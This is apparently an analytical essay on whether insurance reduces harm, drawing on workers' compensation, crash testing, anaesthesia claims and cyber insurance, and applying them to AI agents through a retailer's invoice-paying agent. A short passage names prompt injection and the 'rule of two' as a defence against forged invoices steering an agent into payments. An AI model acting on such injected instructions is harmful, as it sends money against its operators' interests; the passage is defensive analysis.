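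Going further back doesn't solve the problem, because the laws changed what people reported. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *A Prelude to the Welfare State*, found that bureaus of labour recorded two to ten times as many serious nonfatal accidents after compensation began. In Ohio, which also tightened its reporting rules, the number rose from 795 in 1910 to 7,344 in 1912, while deaths rose only from 163 to 195. Workers who expected to be paid had begun to report their injuries, so recorded accidents increased far more than the actual danger. An actuarial paper, *Has the Industrial Accident Rate Declined Since 1913*, describes a bias in the other direction. Official figures on insured workers left out many very small firms and probably showed a better accident record than the average.

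Deaths are harder to hide, and in the steel industry the death rate fell by about two thirds between 1910–1913 and 1937–1939. Large steel companies had taken up safety with enthusiasm, but Aldrich also gives causes that had little to do with insurance. Fewer workers were new to their jobs, and electric power improved the lighting and replaced some dangerous machinery. Injuries can also fall because the mix of jobs changes. *Occupational Safety and Workmens Compensation* gives 1968 injury rates of 40.8 in coal mining and 2.0 in banking, so a country has fewer injuries when workers move from mines to banks, even if no mine gets safer.

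Comparing states that changed their laws at different times is more informative. James Chelius did this in the 1970s and found that deaths from machinery fell after states introduced workers' compensation, but in the 1980s Price Fishback made the same comparison for coal mining and found that deaths rose. The difference is likely due in part to supervision. Coal miners worked in separate underground rooms where a foreman rarely saw them, and most were paid by the ton, so they may have taken more risks once they had some protection against lost wages. A report from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, describes the same possible effect of higher benefits today, mainly for less serious injuries.

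Small firms improved less than large ones, which Aldrich attributes to their premiums barely varying with their accident records. Insurers had reason to do this, because a small firm's injury count depends heavily on chance. At the 1926 injury rate, a workshop with 20 employees would have about one injury a year, so a year without any might be luck. A steelworks with 5,000 employees would have about 240, enough to show whether its safety engineers were reducing injuries. The Cato Institute's article also finds that the evidence for experience rating (basing premiums on a firm's past claims) is strongest among larger firms.

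### Cars

American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959 and still pay for it. The institute crashes new cars into barriers, measures how well they protect a dummy, and publishes the results as grades. It can't stop anyone from selling a car, but manufacturers redesign their cars to avoid the bad publicity of a poor grade. Trout and colleagues describe a cycle in which better designs let regulators raise the legal minimum, and the institute then makes its tests harder.

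The grades seem to predict deaths in real crashes. In a 2011 study, IIHS researchers found that drivers of cars with a good grade in the side-impact test were about 70% less likely to die in a driver-side crash than drivers of cars with a poor grade. The institute was evaluating its own test, but it counted deaths in police-reported crashes.

Insurers helped make airbags standard by lobbying and suing for a federal rule that carmakers opposed. Premium discounts alone had not put airbags in most cars. In 1981 the federal traffic safety agency cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts. The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not properly justified the cancellation. Congress later required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year. The agency estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives between 1987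 and 2017.

Some claims about the institute's impact are much too strong. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist write that it contributed to a 90% drop in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. All three worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which wants to build a similar business around AI. Their claim is technically true, but most of the drop happened before the institute existed. American road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million miles in 1921 to about 5 in 1960, and then to about 1.5 in 2000. The later fall of about 70% is still impressive, but it coincided with federal safety standards, seat belt laws, a campaign against drunk driving, better roads and faster emergency care.

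Trout and colleagues also make a narrower claim that is easier to believe. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and they attribute much of this drop to designs that the institute's ratings prompted. The institute began grading roof strength in 2009, but the federal government issued a stricter roof-strength rule that same year and side airbags were becoming more common, so the share of the drop they credit to the ratings is a judgment.

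Compulsory liability insurance, which began in Massachusetts in 1927, also gave the insurers many crash claims to learn from and a large, steady income to fund the institute.

### Anaesthesia

A patient under a general anaesthetic can suffer brain damage within minutes if the oxygen supply fails, for example because the breathing tube has gone into the gullet. In the 1970s anaesthetists often noticed the failure only when the patient's colour or heartbeat changed. The victims' families sued, and malpractice premiums rose steeply.

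In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists started the Closed Claims Project by persuading malpractice insurers to let anaesthetists read their files on closed cases. The anaesthetists recorded, in a standard form, what had gone wrong and whether better care might have prevented it. In 1990 Caplan and colleagues published an analysis of 1,541 claims. Breathing problems accounted for about a third of them, and 85% of those patients had died or suffered brain damage. A single hospital might see only one such case in several years and attribute it to bad luck.

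Two devices could give an early warning. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows whether the tube is in the windpipe. The Harvard hospitals adopted monitoring standards in 1985. They owned their insurer, an arrangement called a captive, so they paid for their own mistakes. The society adopted similar basic standards in 1986 and required pulse oximetry from 1990. Doctors elsewhere had a strong reason to follow the standards, because a doctor who broke them would struggle to defend a lawsuit. Insurers also cut premiums by 15–25% for those who adopted the recommended practices, according to Trout and colleagues.

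The usual evidence of success is the fall in deaths from anaesthesia, from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues say the project is widely regarded as a major cause of this fall. Robert Lagasse disputed the figures in 2002. He reviewed the published studies, added data from two hospital networks, and put the rate at about 1 in 13,000. Studies differ in how they attribute deaths to anaesthesia and in how ill their patients were, so rates from different decades may not be comparable. Training and drugs also improved during this period.

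Trout and colleagues also report that death and permanent brain damage made up 56% of claims in the 1970s and 32% in the 1990s. This share could have fallen because milder claims increased, even if severe injuries did not become rarer. For example, if severe claims stayed at 56 while milder claims rose from 44 to 119, the share would drop to 32%. The falling premiums are better evidence of improved safety, because insurers lose money if they cut prices while claims stay high.

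Even the value of the pulse oximeter is hard to prove. Moller and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial of about 20,800 patients, published in 1993. The oximeter detected many more episodes of low oxygen, but deaths did not differ significantly between the two groups. But at a death rate of 1 in 10,000, each group would have had about one death from the anaesthetic, so the trial was far too small to detect even a large reduction in deaths. Most anaesthetists would not work without an oximeter, and they are probably right.

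### What the successes had in common

These cases came to share five conditions, although the mill owners had few of them in 1835 and the others took decades to develop them. Insurers have also had successes elsewhere, such as in nuclear power, and disappointments, such as in cyber insurance, but these five conditions are enough for a useful test for AI agents.

| Condition | Clearest example | Do AI agents have it in 2026? |
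| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent, visible losses | Workplace injuries | In part; many losses go unreported |
| A test that predicts the losses | Crash grades | Tests exist, but with no proven link to claims |
| Pooled claims data | Anaesthesia | No |
| A known remedy | Fire doors, airbags | For some failures |
| A law or liability rule behind the cover or the standard | Workers' compensation | Ordinary liability, but no general duty to insure |

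Losses from AI are growing, but few are publicly recorded. CSIS cites a count of 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% in a year. Ohio alone recorded twenty times as many serious workplace accidents in 1912. The true number of AI failures must be much higher, since a retailer whose agent refunds the wrong customer has no reason to tell anyone, just as workers had little reason to report injuries before workers' compensation. If insurers start to pay for agents' mistakes, reported incidents will probably jump, but that increase would not show that agents had become more dangerous.

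The losses also vary too much in size to have a meaningful average. CSIS compares the CAD 812 that Air Canada had to pay over its chatbot's false advice with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Losses from a narrower kind of agent, such as one that pays suppliers, would be easier to compare.

Trout and colleagues suggest measuring how often an agent fails at realistic tasks and how badly it behaves when experts attack it, and using the results in place of the accident records that insurers lack. The idea is sensible, and AI agents are cheaper to test than cars, since simulating a thousand invoices costs less than wrecking one car. But somebody still has to check whether agents with good scores cause fewer losses once companies use them, as the IIHS researchers did for cars with the side-impact test. That requires claims data, which insurers do not yet share.

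Even when they do, the data will age quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that a cycle of building, using and learning from an AI agent takes about eight months, compared with about ten years for a car. They hope this means safety could improve faster than it did for cars. It could, but an insurance claim can easily take longer than eight months to settle, and by then the company may have replaced the agent. The Closed Claims Project could learn from old files because patients' need for oxygen did not change between 1975 and 1990. Claims about agents will stay useful longest when they concern the systems around the agent, such as a payment system with no daily limit, because replacing the model does not change those systems.

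Some remedies are already known, such as the "rule of two", which Trout and colleagues recommend as a defence against prompt injection. Under this rule, an agent may do at most two of the following: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and communicate with outsiders or make important changes. The retailer's agent does all three, because it reads invoices that anyone could have sent, sees the company's accounts and sends payments. Keeping the clerk's approval for payments would fix this, but the managers want the agent so that they can remove that step. Drivers, by contrast, could have an airbag without giving up what they bought the car for. And for an agent that occasionally misjudges a refund, no remedy is as dependable as a fire door is against fire.

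Legal pressure may be the main thing missing for AI agents. American states required employers to insure against injuries and most drivers to insure against crashes, and malpractice suits pushed doctors to buy insurance. Builders must follow the electrical code wherever it is law. The retailer has no such duty. It has a reason to avoid paying forged invoices, because it loses the money itself, but less reason to worry about harm to others that they may never notice or sue over.

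Compulsory insurance would not be enough for a retailer of this size, though. With only a few claims a year, its premium could be almost flat, like those of the small workshops in the 1920s. An insurer would have to lower the premium for safeguards it can check, such as a payment cap, before the retailer's own losses show whether they work.

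## When does insurance reduce harm, and why did cyber insurance fall short?

Suppose an insurer offers the retailer a lower premium for capping the agent's payments at $5,000 a day. The managers install the cap, but because the insurer now bears most of the cost of a mistake, they also stop asking the clerk to check unusual invoices. The cap could prevent more losses than the missing checks allow, or fewer. Legal scholars have argued for more than a decade about which effect is usually larger, and cyber insurance is the closest thing they have to a test case for AI.

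### Insurers as private regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can regulate safety and sometimes do it better than governments. An insurer has to collect information about risks anyway in order to set its prices, and it loses customers or money if it sets them badly. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer also gains from every accident that doesn't happen. The usual tools would apply to the retailer's agent like this:

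- The insurer charges less if the retailer has good safeguards or few past claims.
- It leaves the first part of each loss, called the deductible, with the retailer. With a deductible of $2,000, the retailer would still pay for nearly every mistaken refund itself.
- It covers the agent only on certain conditions, such as a daily payment cap.
- It inspects and advises. Pollution insurers send engineers to examine landfills, and an insurer could similarly send someone to try forged invoices on the agent.
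- It refuses claims from customers who broke the conditions or gave false answers on the application form.

Ben-Shahar and Logue explain in their article for the Cato Institute that insurers can do much less checking because they can refuse a claim if the customer's answers were false. An insurer can accept most application forms as they are and closely examine only those of customers who later make a claim, because the threat of losing cover gives applicants a reason to answer truthfully. They also see an advantage in using prices instead of rules. A regulator has to decide whether every firm needs a second approval on large payments, while an insurer can offer a discount that matches the expected saving and let each firm decide whether the extra work is worth it.

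Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that these tools mostly undo carelessness that insurance creates. A deductible makes the retailer more careful than it would be with full cover, but no more careful than it was before it bought insurance. They call this damage control, and they doubt that insurers often reduce losses below what they would be without insurance.

Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, observes that insurers do surprisingly little direct regulation, such as inspecting a customer and telling it what to change. One possible reason is the law on negligent inspection. In many American states, if an insurer inspects a factory and overlooks a dangerous machine, people the machine later injures can sue the insurer. An insurer that never inspects the factory avoids this risk.

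Avraham and Porat are more critical of insurers in *The Dark Side of Insurance*. They argue that insurers often cut costs by shifting losses onto policyholders or victims, for example by wrongly denying claims, which makes nobody safer. They also suspect that insurers as a group prefer a fairly dangerous world, because people don't buy insurance against risks that have disappeared. That is hard to believe as a general rule, given how hard car insurers fought for airbags. Their argument about shifting losses is stronger, and it matters in cyber insurance.

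### Moral hazard against the insurer's efforts

Both sides can list examples, so *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines what separates the successes from the failures. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), has a commercial interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

The framework starts from an ideal firm that knows its risks and pays for all the harm it causes. Such a firm adds precautions until the next one would cost more than it saves. Real firms often take less care because of factors Trout calls distortions. A firm may own too little to compensate its victims, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. It may be racing a competitor to launch a product, or its managers may be overconfident. Insurance adds moral hazard, which raises losses, while the insurer's efforts reduce them.

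Trout draws this as a diagram, but it also works as a sum of expected yearly losses:

Without insurance: L + D

With insurance: L + D + M − R

Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts prevent more loss (R) than moral hazard adds (M). Trout calls this a net regulatory effect. The insurer has little room to achieve it if the extra loss from distortions (D) is small, because pushing losses below the level that would remain even with ideal care (L) would cost more than it saves.

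Here are some invented numbers for two of the retailer's risks:

| Expected yearly losses | Forged and duplicate invoices | A leak of customers' bank details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With ideal care | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Without insurance | $45,000 | $100,000 |
| With insurance alone | $65,000 | $115,000 |
| With insurance plus conditions | $50,000 | $65,000 |
| Net effect of insurance | +$5,000 | −$35,000 |

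The retailer loses its own money when it pays a forged invoice, so it is already careful and D is only $5,000. Insurance makes it careless, and the insurer's conditions restore most of that care but not all of it. A data leak, by contrast, mainly hurts customers, and their claims could exceed everything the retailer owns. Its managers therefore have little reason to worry about damage beyond what the retailer could pay. An insurance premium turns the risk of a leak into a yearly bill that shrinks if the retailer protects the data better.

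Both sides of the debate could cite the invoice column. An insurer could truthfully say that its conditions prevent $15,000 of losses a year, and Abraham and Schwarcz could reply that losses are still $5,000 higher than without insurance. The policy might still be worth buying to protect the retailer from one ruinous night, but it wouldn't make the agent safer.

The leak column has a problem too, because a firm that would go bankrupt before paying its victims has little reason to buy insurance on their behalf. Trout concludes that the law would have to require this insurance, though a bank or payment platform could presumably require it as well.

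Research on pollution insurance roughly fits the framework. In the studies that Trout reviews, cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made it worse, while cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced them. In one of the tank studies, from 2011, Haitao Yin and colleagues found that leaks fell by more than 20% after a state closed its public clean-up fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance. The study is good evidence for risk-based prices, but it doesn't compare insurance with no insurance, because the public fund was a kind of insurance that didn't price by risk.

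Close monitoring also seems to reduce harm. Trout cites a study by Jin and Vasserman of American drivers who let their insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and those who volunteered became 30% safer. An insurer could probably monitor an agent's payments similarly, since the payment system already records them.

The type of insurer also matters. According to Trout, mutuals and specialists have the best record, and even the sceptics accept that specialists can reduce losses. One specialist, American Nuclear Insurers, covers only the nuclear industry. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants, and can charge more after a bad inspection. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in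 20,000. Accident data later showed that the insurers were much closer. Their estimate may look more accurate than it was, because premiums usually include a margin for profit and uncertainty, but that margin would be unlikely to explain a 50-fold difference.

People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million and sell smaller ones on standard terms. An insurer will not assign a dedicated engineer to a chain of forty shops, for example.

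### High hopes for cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking, data theft and similar incidents. It seemed to have a lot of potential to reduce harm, because a firm with weak security endangers its customers and business partners but pays for only part of the damage.

Woods and Wolff (2024), in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer*, divide the development of cyber insurance into three phases, centred on experimentation, data breaches and ransomware. A 2002 Californian law contributed a lot to the breach phase by requiring companies to report thefts of personal data. People who learned that their data had been stolen could sue, so companies wanted cover for the lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, cite a 2015 study in which breached firms spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, but only $170,000 on notifying victims.

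Early policies used some of the tools that Ben-Shahar and Logue describe. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, from 2006, reports that insurers refused to cover firms that failed to back up their files. It also predicts that insurers will charge lower premiums to firms that invest in security, giving firms a reason to invest more.

The American government came to share this hope. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to ask how the market could grow faster. In theory, insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked and offer discounts for using them. Insurers could also change their requirements at each annual renewal, while a regulation might take many years to pass.

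### Why premiums did not reward security

The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to strengthen policyholders' security. Their verdict is not neutral, since Schwarcz also co-wrote the 2022 critique of regulation by insurance, but their account of what went wrong is detailed and Trout accepts much of it.

Insurers lacked data on cyber incidents from the start. Apart from breaches of personal data, companies mostly did not have to report incidents, and they kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Many would still keep quiet today. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) cites a survey of security leaders in the United States, Britain and Ireland in which 71% said they might not report a breach. The data insurers did collect quickly became outdated, because attackers changed their methods when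 their targets improved their defences.

Insurers also had trouble telling how secure a customer was. Most relied on long questionnaires, which asked, for example, whether a company used encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. A company could truthfully answer yes but still have multi-factor authentication switched off on a few old accounts, and an intruder could get in through one of them.

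A proper technical assessment would have caught more of this, but it costs money and annoys customers. Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) describes pressure from brokers and clients to keep assessments light. A broker works for the buyer and can take the business to an insurer that asks fewer questions, so an insurer that demanded a week of testing could lose the customer, even if the testing would have prevented a breach.

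Most insurers lack a good measure of security, so they set prices mainly by a company's revenue and industry. Suppose two retailers with the same revenue each pay a premium of $40,000, and one of them spends an extra $30,000 a year on security. If that retailer's premium stays at $40,000, it gets no reward from the insurer, which keeps the savings on covered losses.

Insurers learned less than they should have even from their own claims. They often supply the lawyers who oversee the investigation after an attack, and those lawyers sometimes don't want investigators to write down which safeguards were missing, because the victims could use the report in court. This is the clearest case of what Avraham and Porat call shifting losses. Leaving out the missing safeguards may save the insurer money on the lawsuit, but it deprives the insurer of the evidence it needs to set better conditions, and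 sometimes leaves the policyholder not knowing what to fix. The anaesthetists' Closed Claims Project, by contrast, depended on files that recorded the cause of each death.

### The ransomware losses

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's data and demand money to release it. Insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response.

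Trout defends the insurers' pricing, which is usually judged by the loss ratio (claims divided by premiums). The ratio for cyber insurance was a low 32.4% in 2017, despite the huge NotPetya attack that year, and it rose steeply only in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes the rise to the pandemic, when criminals exploited the hurried move to remote work, and notes that loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels.

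The pandemic probably made things worse, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge from 2019, before the pandemic began. NotPetya is also a weak test, because much of the roughly $3 billion it cost insurers was paid under property policies and so did not count in the cyber figures. A normal loss ratio also does not mean that customers are safe. If an insurer pays out $70 for every $100 in premiums and then doubles its prices, the ratio drops to 35% even if the number of attacks stays the same.

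Insurance may even have encouraged ransomware attacks. Avraham and Porat argue that when insurers pay ransoms, they finance further attacks, which increase demand for insurance. They report that ransomware attacks rose by 300% in 2020, but criminals had many other reasons to attack companies that year, so the increase doesn't show how much insurance contributed.

### The controls insurers demanded

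After these losses, insurers became stricter. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) says insurers now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, software that monitors a company's computers for signs of an intruder. Insurers also now scan customers' systems for weaknesses throughout the year instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire.

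These are sensible demands. Pain and Romanosky cite an estimate that simple measures such as multi-factor authentication could have prevented more than 94% of data breaches in 2024. That sounds too high, but even half that share would be a lot. The estimate also suggests that many companies still lacked basic protection years after insurers began to insist on it, perhaps because many of them had no cyber insurance.

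Companies seem to respond to what insurers ask for. FIR Risk Advisory's *When Insurance Becomes a Security Tool* describes a 2025 University of California, Berkeley study of health care in which 80% of respondents had added controls, staff or audits to qualify for cover or reduce their premiums. Whether these companies then had fewer breaches matters more, but the evidence on that is thin.

The most careful comparison is *MythBusters* (2026), by the insurance broker Marsh and the University of St. Gallen. It used more than ten years of data on clients with less than $1 billion in revenue. It grouped firms whose risk had followed similar trends and compared how risk then changed for those that bought cyber insurance and those that did not, adjusting for size, industry and location. It found no evidence that buying insurance increased the risk of a ransomware attack.

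Marsh, which sells cyber insurance, presents this finding as good news for buyers. It slightly eases concerns about moral hazard and about criminals targeting insured firms. But if insurers' conditions were preventing many attacks, the risk should have fallen after firms bought cover, and Marsh reports no such fall. The study may have missed one because insured firms have more reason to tell their broker about an attack, which would make their record look worse. The data also cover many years before insurers tightened their demands, and the study counts attacks without measuring the damage they did.

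The effect on damage could be larger, because endpoint detection is meant to catch intruders who have already got in. Carrier Management (2025) quotes an industry report that found lower insured losses from ransomware in 2025 and attributed them to policyholders' better detection and response. According to the report, an attack that reaches data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times more than one the company stops early. The fall in losses is consistent with the new controls working, but it covers only part of one year and could have other causes, such as police action against the gangs.

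Forrester's *The State Of Cyber Insurance, 2025* (2025) reports that companies with standalone cyber policies have fewer breaches. But insurers turn away applicants with poor security, so selection may explain the difference, as with the factory mutuals.

In a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies, Pain and Romanosky think cyber insurance has improved customers' security, but that its promise as a stronger influence on security is "yet to be fully realised". Most insurers struggle to assess cyber risk because they cannot see much of a client's internal systems. A scan from outside may find a server that the company forgot to update, but it won't show who can log in to the payroll system. Many customers also don't use the free or discounted security services that come with their policies, partly because they worry that the insurer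 will use what it learns to raise their premiums.

On this evidence, insurers probably got companies to adopt a few basic controls faster than they would have on their own. This took more than a decade and a wave of expensive claims, and it is still unclear how many breaches the controls have prevented.

### Two readings for AI

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do even worse with AI. They expect many AI failures to go unreported, as cyber incidents did. AI systems are harder to assess than ordinary computer networks, and experts agree less about which safeguards work. Many companies also depend on the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims from many policyholders at once. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that liability and insurance will help companies absorb the cost of AI failures but will do little to prevent them, and that governments should instead require reporting, audits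 and tests early on.

Insurers may be able to price some AI risks, such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are frequent and hard to hide. A few insurers have also for years sold guarantees that an AI product will perform a narrow task to a certain standard. An agent that only pays invoices is closer to these cases than a general-purpose assistant is. Its mistakes can be measured in dollars, and an auditor can find many of them by comparing payments with orders.

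Trout's 2026 article replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that missing data is a problem for every new risk, and that insurers can make up for some of it by testing AI systems, which is much easier than stress-testing a nuclear plant. This is a good answer to the shortage of past claims, but it doesn't address pressure from brokers, who could object to a week of test attacks on a client's agent just as they objected to technical security assessments.

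Trout also argues in the reply that a premium that rises with the scale of a company's AI use will discourage reckless expansion, even if the insurer ignores the company's precautions. Basing the premium on revenue may work for a model provider, whose revenue grows as more people use its models. But the retailer's revenue stays about the same when its agent starts paying invoices without the clerk's approval, so its premium would not rise. The insurer would have to base the premium on something closer to the risk, such as how much money the agent can send without approval.

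Trout thinks insurers could be especially useful for catastrophic risks, because an insurer that one event could ruin has a strong reason to study the danger and insist on safeguards. Avraham and Porat, though generally pessimistic, make the same exception for catastrophes. But an insurer can also protect itself by refusing the risk, and cyber insurers have often done so by excluding state-sponsored attacks and limiting how much cover they sell. Trout expects insurers to do the same with AI unless governments intervene, and would like AI companies to form a mutual insurer, with compulsory insurance as a fallback.

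The two sides therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. Both expect insurers to disappoint if governments leave the market alone, criticise lawyers who hide the causes of an incident to protect a client in court, and welcome California's 2025 law requiring large AI companies to disclose their safeguards. They disagree mainly about whether better information would make insurers effective. Trout thinks it could, if the law also made clear who is liable, and AIUC would have more to sell if Trout is right. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt it for most kinds of AI, but think even cyber insurers would have done better with earlier reporting rules. The United States did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, ten years after the meeting in Washington.

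## Are insurers covering AI agents or excluding them?

An insurer has little reason to ask about an AI agent's safeguards until it has decided whether to cover the agent's mistakes. At the end of 2026, most insurers seem undecided. Some have begun to exclude AI, a smaller number sell policies that explicitly cover it, and many still use wording that predates agents. A company can easily hold several policies that treat the same mistake differently. The table shows what each approach would mean for the retailer whose agent makes payments.

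| Approach | What happens after a loss | Does the insurer set conditions for the agent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent coverage: the policy neither names nor excludes AI | The insurer may pay, perhaps after a dispute | No |
| Exclusion: the policy removes AI losses | The retailer pays | No |
| Sub-limit: the policy covers AI losses up to a lower limit | The insurer pays up to, say, $250,000 on a $5 million policy | Sometimes |
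| Affirmative coverage: the policy names AI losses and its terms for paying them | The insurer pays if the retailer kept to the terms | Usually |

### How much of the risk is silent

Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage as of March 2026, mostly in cyber, general liability, directors' liability and technology errors policies. The figure comes from a fact sheet by Aon, a large insurance broker that employs three of the co-authors and advises clients on this problem. It can't be a precise measurement, because insurers by definition don't track silent coverage. But the true share probably isn't small, since few policies name AI.

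Insurers know little about what their clients do with AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market in mid-2025 and warned that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, according to CSIS. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Together, these results should worry an underwriter, although they could both be accurate, because a firm that uses only chatbots can manage them well without any rules for agents.

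Clients may also be too confident that they are covered. The Geneva Association (2025) surveyed 600 firms in six countries and found that more than 60% of the medium and large ones believed their insurance already covered generative AI. Many of them could be right under silent coverage, but that could change when their policies come up for renewal.

An insurer that doesn't know about the agent can't react when the retailer removes the clerk's approval. Trout and colleagues add that insurers learn slowly from silent claims because the losses are spread across several types of policy and nobody records them as AI losses.

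### What the exclusions remove

The standard American exclusions for generative AI are three optional forms that the Insurance Services Office (ISO) introduced in January 2026 (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest, CG 40 47, removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a general liability policy. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes injury and damage from cover for a firm's products and completed work.

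All three depend on a definition of generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including computer code. Trout and colleagues find the definition workable for an exclusion but point out that it treats a program that drafts a paragraph and waits the same as an agent that plans and acts. ISO confirmed in July that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

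The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over how broadly they apply. Suppose a retailer uses an AI system to draft the safety leaflet for a kettle, an employee rewrites half of it, and a customer who follows the leaflet is scalded. The insurer would blame the AI draft to deny coverage, and the retailer would respond that the employee's changes caused the injury. American courts usually read unclear exclusions against the insurer that wrote them, so the retailer might win, but it would first have to pay lawyers to contest the exclusion.

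The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed much broader wording, excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that an allegation would be enough for the exclusion to apply. If a customer slips on a wet floor and claims that the retailer's AI scheduling software left no cleaner on duty, the insurer could try to refuse an otherwise ordinary claim. Such an exclusion also gives the retailer no reason to make its agent safer, because no safeguard would restore the cover.

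However, the general liability exclusions change very little for the retailer's payments, because that policy would not have covered a forged invoice anyway. CSIS overlooks such existing gaps in coverage when it uses a chart of 14 AI risks and eight types of policy to show that insurers are retreating. It counts 90 of the 112 combinations as "excluded", but many of these would be excluded without AI too. Employment insurance, for example, isn't expected to cover patent infringement. The Geneva Association adapted the chart from Aon material dated 2023, well before the new exclusions took effect.

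### Filed exclusions and used exclusions

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. Many American insurers must file new policy wording with state regulators before using it. The Information, a news outlet, reported in April that regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants and says Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests.

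These figures count requests, not policies. An insurer with four subsidiaries that each file in 30 states makes 120 requests, and could win approval for all of them without adding the exclusion to any policy. AIG, for example, obtained the option to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to use it. The count can also miss exclusions that are in use, because specialist "surplus lines" insurers generally don't have to file their wording.

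Still, Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, thinks the rise in filings is likely a prelude to insurers using the exclusions. By November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, was telling brokers that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients had not checked theirs. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, interviewed Erin Kenneally, who says insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally's company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits if they are worried. None of these sources gives the most important number, the share of policies that now contain an exclusion.

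Other insurers are adding cover. CSIS reports that the insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026, and that underwriters at Beazley ask about AI governance as a condition of cover. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when an AI model fails to meet an agreed accuracy or error rate. Newer specialists offer limits of up to $25 million or $50 million, sometimes with a safety certificate. Trout and colleagues consider these limits far too low for the largest companies, but $25 million would probably be plenty for a chain of forty shops. The retailer is more likely to struggle with the price or with finding a policy that fits. The Geneva Association notes that an AI extension to AXA XL's cyber policy mainly serves companies with their own generative models and may not help those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

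### Why insurers hesitate

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI. The table summarises the association's concerns and applies the same criteria to the retailer's agent.

| Criterion | Concern about generative AI | The retailer's payment agent |
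| --- | --- | --- |
| Random losses | Without systematic testing, insurers can't tell whether failures are random | One bad instruction can spoil every similar payment |
| Maximum possible loss | Faulty code or a long-running error could cause enormous losses | Whatever the agent can pay out before someone stops it |
| Average loss | Potentially high | Perhaps $40 for a refund, $50,000 for a forged invoice |
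| Loss frequency | Too little data yet, but probably enough in the medium term | Small mistakes are common enough to count |
| Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to check how clients manage AI | The insurer can't see whether the clerk reads what he approves |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty raises prices, perhaps beyond what small firms can afford | The premium could cancel out the agent's savings |
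| Acceptable coverage limits | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | A modest limit would do |
| Consistency with public policy | Society may object to cover for harmful or biased content | Few people would object to insuring mistaken refunds |
| Legal permissibility | Liability, copyright and AI laws are still changing | Debts to customers and suppliers are fairly clear |

The Geneva Association rated the insurability of generative AI as a whole and found that the worst problems were maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. It acknowledges that these ratings are subjective. It considers older AI systems with narrow tasks relatively insurable. The retailer's agent contains a generative model but has a narrow task, so it falls somewhere between these two categories.

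A few safety requirements would make this agent much easier to insure. A daily payment cap limits the maximum loss, and a lower cap on each payment reduces the average loss. If the insurer can read the payment logs, it doesn't have to rely on the retailer's description of the clerk's work. The Geneva Association suggests that insurers require audits, reporting and limits on use. An insurer that excludes the agent because it can't judge the risk gives up the chance to require the information it needs.

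### One failure, thousands of claims

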